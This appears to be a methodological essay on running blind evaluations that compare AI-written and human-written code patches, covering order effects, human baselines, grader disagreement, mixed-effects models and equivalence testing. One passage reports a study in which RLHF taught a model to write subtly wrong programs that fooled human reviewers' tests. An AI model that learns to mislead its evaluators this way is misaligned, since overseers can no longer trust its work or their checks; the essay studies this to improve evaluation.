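Counterbalancing fails when the order effect is larger for one source than for the other. Suppose the AI and human patches in a study both deserve 7 out of 10, but the AI patches are highly polished. A human patch looks rough after an AI patch and loses 0.8 points, while an AI patch shown after a human one loses only 0.2.

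| Order | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| AI, then human | AI 7.0 | Human 6.2 |
| Human, then AI | Human 7.0 | AI 6.8 |

The AI patches average 6.9 and the human patches 6.6, although the design is balanced. The false lead of 0.3 is half the difference between the two losses. If both losses had been 0.5, both sources would have averaged 6.75.

The first scores are comparable because each maintainer gave theirs before seeing another patch, and the organisers had randomly chosen which source each maintainer started with. The organisers could therefore use those scores alone. But using only first scores throws away half of the verdicts, and comparing different maintainers brings back the noise from some being stricter than others.

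The second scores could also arise because tired maintainers are harsher on human patches than on AI ones, whatever they reviewed first. *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (Vegas, Apa and Juristo, 2016) explains that a design with only the orders AB and BA can't separate these explanations. Adding one group that reviews two AI patches in a row and another that reviews two human patches can separate them. If a human patch still scores 7.0 after another human patch, the AI patch caused the drop. If it scores 6.2 there too, the drop came from being reviewed second.

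In medicine, researchers reduce carryover by waiting until the first drug has left the patient's body. Vegas and colleagues point out that this doesn't work in software, because people can't unlearn a technique. A maintainer can't unlearn how a bug was fixed either. They give researchers three options: use separate groups, build carryover into the design and the analysis, or leave it out of both and discuss how it might have affected the result.

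Testing for carryover and ignoring it if the test finds nothing is not a safe alternative, because such tests miss real effects and also raise false alarms. Vegas and colleagues cite an analysis that applied one such test, with a 10% false-alarm rate, to 324 AB/BA experiments. Chance alone would produce about 32 positive results, and there were 37 for one outcome and 34 for another.

The number of possible carryover effects also grows quickly as the sequence gets longer. According to *Principled analysis of crossover designs* (2025), with two treatments, changing the one just before place *t* can have 2ᵗ⁻¹ different effects, depending on the rest of the sequence. The second place has two, one for an AI patch and one for a human patch, as in the table, and the twentieth has 524,288. No study can estimate them all, so researchers have to assume that most are equal or zero.

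#### What researchers do in practice

Vegas and colleagues examined 38 software research papers from 2012 to 2014 that used crossover designs and found none that dealt with carryover properly. Only two mentioned it, and both confused it with learning or tiredness, which come from the passage of time regardless of what the person did first.

Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024) followed this up by examining 67 crossover experiments whose reports cited the earlier guidelines. They checked how each experiment handled four problems: learning or tiredness, a sequence that happens to be favourable, differences between people, and carryover. Researchers had dealt properly with 29.5% of these problems and ignored 47% completely. Only two of the 67 analyses included carryover. Researchers who cite the guidelines are presumably more careful than average, so the field as a whole probably does worse.

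Some of the researchers argued that their balanced design had already solved the problem. Frattini and colleagues answer that balancing separates order effects from the comparison of treatments but leaves them in the data. In the 60% example, a maintainer's choices vary with position as well as quality, and an analysis that omits position treats the variation it causes as noise.

### METR's test of its waves

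METR's maintainers saw the same problems several times, so they might have become harsher as they got to know a problem, or more lenient as they got used to it. METR therefore tested whether the wave number predicted the merge decision, controlling for the model that wrote the patch and the problem it addressed.

The test covered 329 reviews. Each later wave raised the probability of a merge by 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.037 (p = 0.67). The 95% interval is

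0.016 ± 1.96 × 0.037 = −0.057 to +0.089

so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 5.7 points per wave to a rise of 8.9. The interval is probably a little too narrow, because only four people made all the decisions.

This makes a steep, steady drift unlikely, such as maintainers becoming ten points harsher with every wave. But smaller drifts could still add up, and over the five steps from a first wave to a sixth, the interval includes anything from a fall of 28 points to a rise of 44. METR is right that there is no evidence of an order effect, but this falls well short of showing that there was none.

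The test also checks only whether the average changed from one wave to the next, so it could miss other order effects. Maintainers could have grown tired within each wave and started the next one fresh, or one maintainer could have become stricter while another became more lenient. A very good patch could have made the next one look worse, and a maintainer who had seen the human solution could have judged later AI patches against it.

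METR could test some of these possibilities with the records of an ordinary review. It could check whether maintainers tired by comparing their verdicts on patches they reviewed early and late in each wave. It could check for carryover by comparing verdicts on AI patches that maintainers reviewed before the human patch for the same problem with verdicts on those they reviewed after it. With 47 human patches, though, METR could detect only a large effect.

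### Side by side, one at a time, or separate evaluators

The organisers can also choose a form of judgement that avoids some order effects altogether.

| Form of judgement | Main order effects | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Two patches side by side | Position in the pair; tiredness across pairs | Each patch is always judged against the other |
| One patch at a time, all sources | Place in the sequence; carryover | Carryover that differs by direction |
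| Separate evaluators for each source | Place in the sequence; shifting standards | Many more evaluators |

A maintainer who judges two patches side by side can go back and forth between them, so a special case noticed in one can inform the reading of both. This makes the comparison fairer than rating them one after the other. But the verdict also depends on the contrast between the patches, and a polished AI patch may make an acceptable human one look poor.

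Evaluators who see only one source can't carry an impression from it to the other, but they can still adapt to what they see. Maintainers who read ten polished AI patches may come to expect polish and mark down the merely good ones, while another group, with ten rougher patches, may relax its standards. Both groups might then give an average of 7 despite the difference in quality. To check for this, the organisers can put the same two or three patches into both piles. If the groups score those differently, their standards have diverged. The organisers could also ask each maintainer for only one verdict, which removes every order effect but requires many more maintainers.

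Separate groups require more evaluators than a crossover, and how many more depends on how much evaluators differ in strictness. Kitchenham, Madeyski and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of the Correlation in Crossover Experiments*, point out that the benefit of a crossover depends on the correlation *r* between one person's results under the two treatments, and that few researchers report it. If each person gives one score per source, separate groups need 2 / (1 − *r*) times as many people for the same precision. To match a crossover with 20 maintainers, separate groups need 40 maintainers in total if *r* is 0, 80 if it is 0.5, and 200 if it is 0.8.

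Few projects have 80 maintainers, so most studies will need each maintainer to judge patches from several sources. For estimating how many patches a project would merge, the best compromise is probably to have maintainers rate patches one at a time, in balanced waves. The organisers should compare the first wave's results with those from all the waves. In the first wave nobody has seen another patch for the same task, so a gap between the sources that appears only later may be carryover.

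## What a successful blind cannot rule out

Suppose a guess test shows that the maintainers couldn't tell the sources apart, the organisers balanced the order, and the maintainers still preferred the human patches. Prejudice and order effects can't explain that preference, but it may not mean that people write better code than the AI. Whether it does depends on how each source produced its patches, which patches the organisers chose, what the maintainers reward, and how precisely the study measured the preference.

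### Unequal conditions of production

In METR's study, each model had one attempt, while the human patches were final versions that had been through review. This favours the human patches. Suppose maintainers accept 34 of a model's 100 patches. If one round of comments let the model fix a third of the other 66, its acceptance rate would rise to 56% with no change to the model.

Organisers can pass the maintainers' comments to the AI, then ask the maintainers for a second verdict on the revised patch. They should forward only the revised code, because an AI's written reply to a comment may be easy to recognise. An easier option is to use the first version of each human patch, before anyone commented on it, if the project still has it.

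Other differences favour the AI. GDPval's requests included context that a professional often has to find out first. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse. To learn how an AI would do in an ordinary workplace, organisers should give short requests like these to both the AI and people new to the task.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends that people and AI systems get the same instructions, response format and tools. That is right for comparing abilities, but maintainers who want to know what patches they will receive should let each source work as it usually does, even if the AI makes four attempts and submits the best one.

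Readers need to know the conditions under which people were tested, and researchers often leave them out. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined reports on 101 benchmarks for AI models that interpret images. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, and only one stated a time limit for the human participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, calls for the number of people in the baseline, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, and any important differences between their test and the AI's.

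### Which patches reach the evaluators

METR's averages imply that its maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI patches that had passed the automated tests. The acceptance rate for all the AI patches was about 23%, so an organiser who left out the failed patches would make the AI look much better than it is.

METR selected the human patches even more strictly, since projects had already merged all of them. That suits METR's purpose but would be unfair to the AI in a comparison with all human submissions. Suppose projects merge two thirds of human submissions and METR's maintainers would have rejected the rest. The baseline for all human submissions would then be about 45% (two thirds of 68%), and a model with a 34% acceptance rate would reach 75% of it instead of 50%. Organisers can avoid this by sampling from all human submissions, including those the projects rejected.

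Selection can also distort a comparison between two AI models. In *Enhancing the Non-Functional Quality Compliance of LLM-Generated Code through Quality-Aware Preference Learning* (2025), eight reviewers blindly compared 100 pairs of programs, one by a model and one by an improved version of it. The researchers used only tasks for which both programs ran. They measured correctness separately, but a reader who saw only the blind comparison could be misled. If one model's programs run on 90 of 100 tasks and the other's on 50, this selection drops at least 40 tasks for which only the first model produced a program that ran. The organisers can count a program that doesn't run as a loss, or report how often each model's programs ran.

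### Missing tools and convincing mistakes

METR's maintainers had to review changes without the automatic checks that normally run on them. The lack of checks helps whichever source makes more of the mistakes they would catch, and METR's data isn't enough to tell which source that was. METR could rebuild each project's old software environment so that the checks work, or provide the checks for a random half of the reviews and see whether the verdicts change.

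Reviewers can also miss mistakes when they do have tools. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked ten students with programming experience to judge whether programs written by a language model were correct. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. They didn't know whether the model had written it before or after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people approve of.

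The training raised the students' approval rate by 14.3 percentage points but barely improved the programs. The share of wrong verdicts rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the students approved the wrong program 18.3 points more often after training. The model had learned to write partly incorrect programs that passed the students' tests. Its programs were also less readable, which probably made the mistakes harder to find.

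The researchers simulated human approval by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because students in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. Commercial models are trained differently, so the size of the effect may differ. But any model trained on human approval may learn what reviewers fail to check, which biases the result in the AI's favour even when the source is hidden. Organisers can measure this bias by including patches with known faults and by running thorough tests that the evaluators never see.

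Polish is a weak guide to correctness. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026) found that correct AI-written programs had better average scores on automatic measures of maintainability. However, in *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026), the model with the best score for code structure solved only 0.7% of the problems. Organisers should therefore ask for separate verdicts on correctness and quality, so that a reviewer who likes a patch's layout doesn't also give it credit for working.

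### A taste that all the evaluators share

In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) had 73 experts compare 2,944 pairs of Python programs. The programs in each pair solved the same problem but differed in one respect, such as the number of comments or how far the code was divided into small units. The researchers treated neither program as the correct choice.

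If all of a study's maintainers dislike code comments and the AI writes many, the AI will lose. Reviewing more patches makes that result more precise without removing the bias. Any preference the maintainers share counts against whichever source departs from it. That will often be the AI, because a project's contributors have learned what its maintainers like.

Whether this is an error depends on the question. If a project wants to know which patches it would merge, its maintainers' taste should count. To find out whether AI code is worse in general, the organisers need evaluators from several projects and should report the results for each project. They can also put some preferences into the instructions. *SWE-IF* (2025) tested 31 AI models and found that a score combining correctness with how well the models followed instructions about the code predicted human preferences much better than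 either measure alone.

### When experts disagree

Two GDPval graders who judged the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time. To see what this could do to a win rate, set ties aside and suppose that every comparison has a correct answer. Each grader gets it wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.71

The solution below one half is e ≈ 0.18. If the AI's work is really better in 70% of comparisons, the graders will prefer it in

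0.70 × 0.82 + 0.30 × 0.18 ≈ 63%

of them. Errors like these pull every win rate towards 50%, which flatters the weaker source. With a majority vote of three graders, the error rate would fall to about 8% and the observed win rate would be about 67%.

This calculation is only a rough guide. Patwardhan and colleagues scored a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and defined agreement as 1 minus the difference between two graders' scores. If one grader chose a tie and the other a win, they count as half agreeing.

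The error rate also can't be 18% for every model. If it were, even a model whose work was always worse would win 18% of its comparisons by mistake, but GPT-4o won only 12.5%. Patwardhan and colleagues found that graders agreed more often about weaker models, whose work is easier to tell from an expert's. If graders have similar tastes, their errors aren't independent, so they can agree often and still be wrong.

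The assumption that a correct answer exists is harder to defend. The same 71% would appear if the graders all agreed on 42% of the comparisons and split evenly on the other 58%, not because anyone made a mistake but because good professionals wanted different things. A win rate of 63% would then be the share of expert judgements in the AI's favour, and correcting it to 70% would be wrong.

In a follow-up, other experts looked at comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, and 23% of their ratings put GPT-5's work ahead. Disagreement between graders would produce about the same rate, whether it comes from error or taste, so this result doesn't show that the first graders were wrong. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons. If two graders disagree 29% of the time, half of those disagreements, or 14.5% of all comparisons, are a loss followed by a win. A second grader would therefore reverse about 14.5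 / 61 = 24% of the losses.

Organisers could distinguish grader error from different standards by showing graders some of the same pairs again a few months later. Graders who often contradict themselves are making errors, while graders who repeat their own verdicts but contradict each other probably have different standards. Organisers could also let two graders who disagree compare their reasons. If one points out a broken formula and the other changes their verdict, the pair had a correct answer that the other had missed.

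### The uncertainty in a human baseline

METR's maintainers accepted 68% of 47 human patches. The standard error of that rate is

√(0.68 × 0.32 / 47) ≈ 0.068

and the 95% interval is 68% ± 13 points, or roughly 55% to 81%. After METR's adjustment, a raw score of 34% could therefore be anything from 34 / 0.81 ≈ 42% to 34 / 0.55 ≈ 62% of the human level. METR's own intervals leave this uncertainty out, as it acknowledges.

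METR's headline result, an adjusted gap of 24.2 points, has a standard error of 2.7, which gives an interval of about 19 to 30 points. Adding the uncertainty in the baseline widens this to roughly 16 to 33. The gap remains clear, but its size is less certain than METR's chart suggests. Comparisons between models are less affected, because METR divides all their scores by the same baseline.

To save time, METR had the maintainers review only a random half of the human patches. Reviewing all 95 would have narrowed the baseline's interval to about ±9 points, and narrowing it to ±5 would take about 330 patches.

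### Hundreds of reviews by four people

The calculation above treats each review as a separate opinion. But four people made all 343 of METR's decisions, and a strict maintainer is strict every time. If *n* reviews come from people who each did *m* of them, and two verdicts by the same person have a correlation of ρ, the reviews are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. METR's maintainers did an average of 86 each. With a correlation of only 0.05, their 343 reviews would tell us as much about maintainers' acceptance rates in general as 65 reviews by 65 different maintainers. Even if the four had reviewed patches for years, the equivalent number could never pass 4 / 0.05 = 80.

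Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, showed how often researchers can find false differences if they ignore this. They simulated ratings of text summaries written by equally good systems. A standard test should have found a false difference in 5% of the simulations, but it found one in about 40% when the same three people rated everything. With 60 people, the rate was still about 8%. They also surveyed 95 real evaluations of summaries, and only 26 fully described how the researchers had divided the ratings among people.

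#### Mixed-effects models

Steen and Markert recommend mixed-effects models, which treat the evaluators and the tasks as samples from larger groups. For the running example, the model could be:

score = average + source effect + maintainer's strictness + maintainer's lean + task's difficulty + task's lean + noise

A maintainer's strictness lowers all of their scores, and their lean is how much more they favour one source than the average maintainer does. Tasks also vary in two ways, since some are hard for everyone and some suit an AI better than a person. The model estimates how much maintainers and tasks vary in both ways and widens the interval for the source effect accordingly. When maintainers accept or reject patches instead of scoring them, the model predicts the log-odds of acceptance.

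When every maintainer judges both sources, differences in strictness largely cancel out of the comparison, but differences in how much each maintainer leans toward one source remain. If those leans have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a study with four maintainers has a standard error of at least 10 / √4 = 5 points, however many patches they review. Sixteen maintainers would halve that minimum to 2.5 points. A mixed-effects model can't make up for having so few maintainers, because four people give only a rough estimate of how much maintainers differ.

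METR calculated its intervals by resampling patches, so they describe how the result might vary with different patches but the same four people. If we treat the adjusted gaps for its three projects (18, 23 and 43 points) as a random sample, the 95% interval for the average project runs from about −4 to +61 points. The gap is clearly positive in each of these three projects, so the uncertainty is about other projects.

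Steen and Markert found that, for a fixed number of reviews, it is better to give each evaluator different items than to have several people judge the same ones. An organiser comparing two sources should therefore recruit more maintainers and give each one different tasks, with both sources' patches for each task. A few tasks should still go to several maintainers so that the organiser can measure how often they agree.

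### Why "no significant difference" is not equality

In the running example, maintainers who didn't know the source accepted 60 of 100 human patches and 55 of 100 AI patches. Even if all the verdicts were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from −19 to +9 points. The difference isn't significant, but the AI's true acceptance rate could still be much lower. A study of this size would detect a real difference of five points only about 11% of the time.

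To show that two sources are practically equal, organisers need an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. The usual method, called two one-sided tests, checks whether the data rule out a difference beyond the margin in either direction. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) shows that at the 5% level this is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

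The interval is 90% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error on its own side. With a margin of 10 points, and independent verdicts, four invented results would come out like this:

| Verdicts per source | Human patches accepted | AI patches accepted | 95% interval for the difference | 90% interval for the difference | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 55% | −18.7 to +8.7 | −16.5 to +6.5 | Neither a difference nor equivalence |
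| 1,000 | 60% | 57% | −7.3 to +1.3 | −6.6 to +0.6 | Equivalent |
| 1,000 | 60% | 55% | −9.3 to −0.7 | −8.6 to −1.4 | Different, but by less than the margin |
| 1,000 | 60% | 48% | −16.3 to −7.7 | −15.6 to −8.4 | Different, possibly by more than the margin |

If the sources are equal, organisers need about 410 independent verdicts for each source to have an 80% chance of passing this test. Halving the margin to 5 points quadruples the number of verdicts needed. Knopov and Shvai examined a comparison of two ways to train an AI model, with two training runs each, and calculated that it had only about a 3% chance of showing equivalence. Twelve runs each would have raised that chance to 80% if the methods were equal.

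The choice of margin can decide whether two things count as equivalent. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared people's ratings of two AI models on a five-point scale. The 90% interval for the difference ran from +0.002 to +0.229, so the models counted as equivalent with the chosen margin of 0.25 but would not have with a margin of 0.2. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, explained why, and reported the results for margins of 5 and 7. For patches, a sensible margin is the difference at which a project would change its policy on AI contributions.

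The same test can also be applied to the Microsoft experiment on AI labels. Its 95% interval for the effect on an author's rated competence implies a 90% interval of about −0.11 to +0.05 standard deviations. That would show equivalence with a margin of 0.15 but not 0.10. Choosing between those margins now would prove little, because the result is already known.

### Deciding the analysis in advance

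Preregistration means publishing a study's plan before collecting the data. Without one, even an analyst who doesn't know which source is which can try several analyses and report the most striking one. With five independent outcomes and no real differences, at least one outcome will be significant at the 5% level in about 23% of studies (1 − 0.95⁵).

For the running example, the plan should name the main outcome, the margin, the number of maintainers and the rules for leaving out a verdict. It should also state how the organisers will treat AI patches that fail the tests and what they will do if the guess test shows that the maintainers recognised the sources. The organisers can correct a mistake in the plan later, as long as they report the change.

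The plan can include checks on the evaluation method. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a way to detect changes in how AI models behave. It compares two samples from the same model, where it should find no difference, and includes cases with a known difference, which it should detect. Organisers of a blind evaluation could similarly split the human patches at random into two groups and compare them, and add a few patches with planted bugs. If the maintainers accept the patches with planted bugs as often as sound ones, finding no difference between human and AI patches is little evidence that they are equally good.

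### Who runs the study

OpenAI ran GDPval and tested its own models in it. OpenAI's staff presumably know best how to prompt those models, and that advantage favours the organiser's own product even when the graders are perfectly blind. It didn't decide the ranking, since a competitor's model came first. In the blind review of runnable programs, the researchers were testing a model they had improved themselves, and the reviewers preferred it.

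One remedy is to let each developer choose the prompts and tools for its own model, within the same budget, and have someone else select the tasks and hold the blinding key. Outside evaluators don't solve the problem if the developer controls what they can publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It let METR share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this protected confidential information that could help other AI developers.

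METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended heavily on them, so readers at least know that evidence is missing. Organisers of a blind evaluation should agree on similar terms before the first review, including the right to publish the result whichever source wins. They should also release the patches, the verdicts and the key where they can, so that people with other interests can repeat the analysis.
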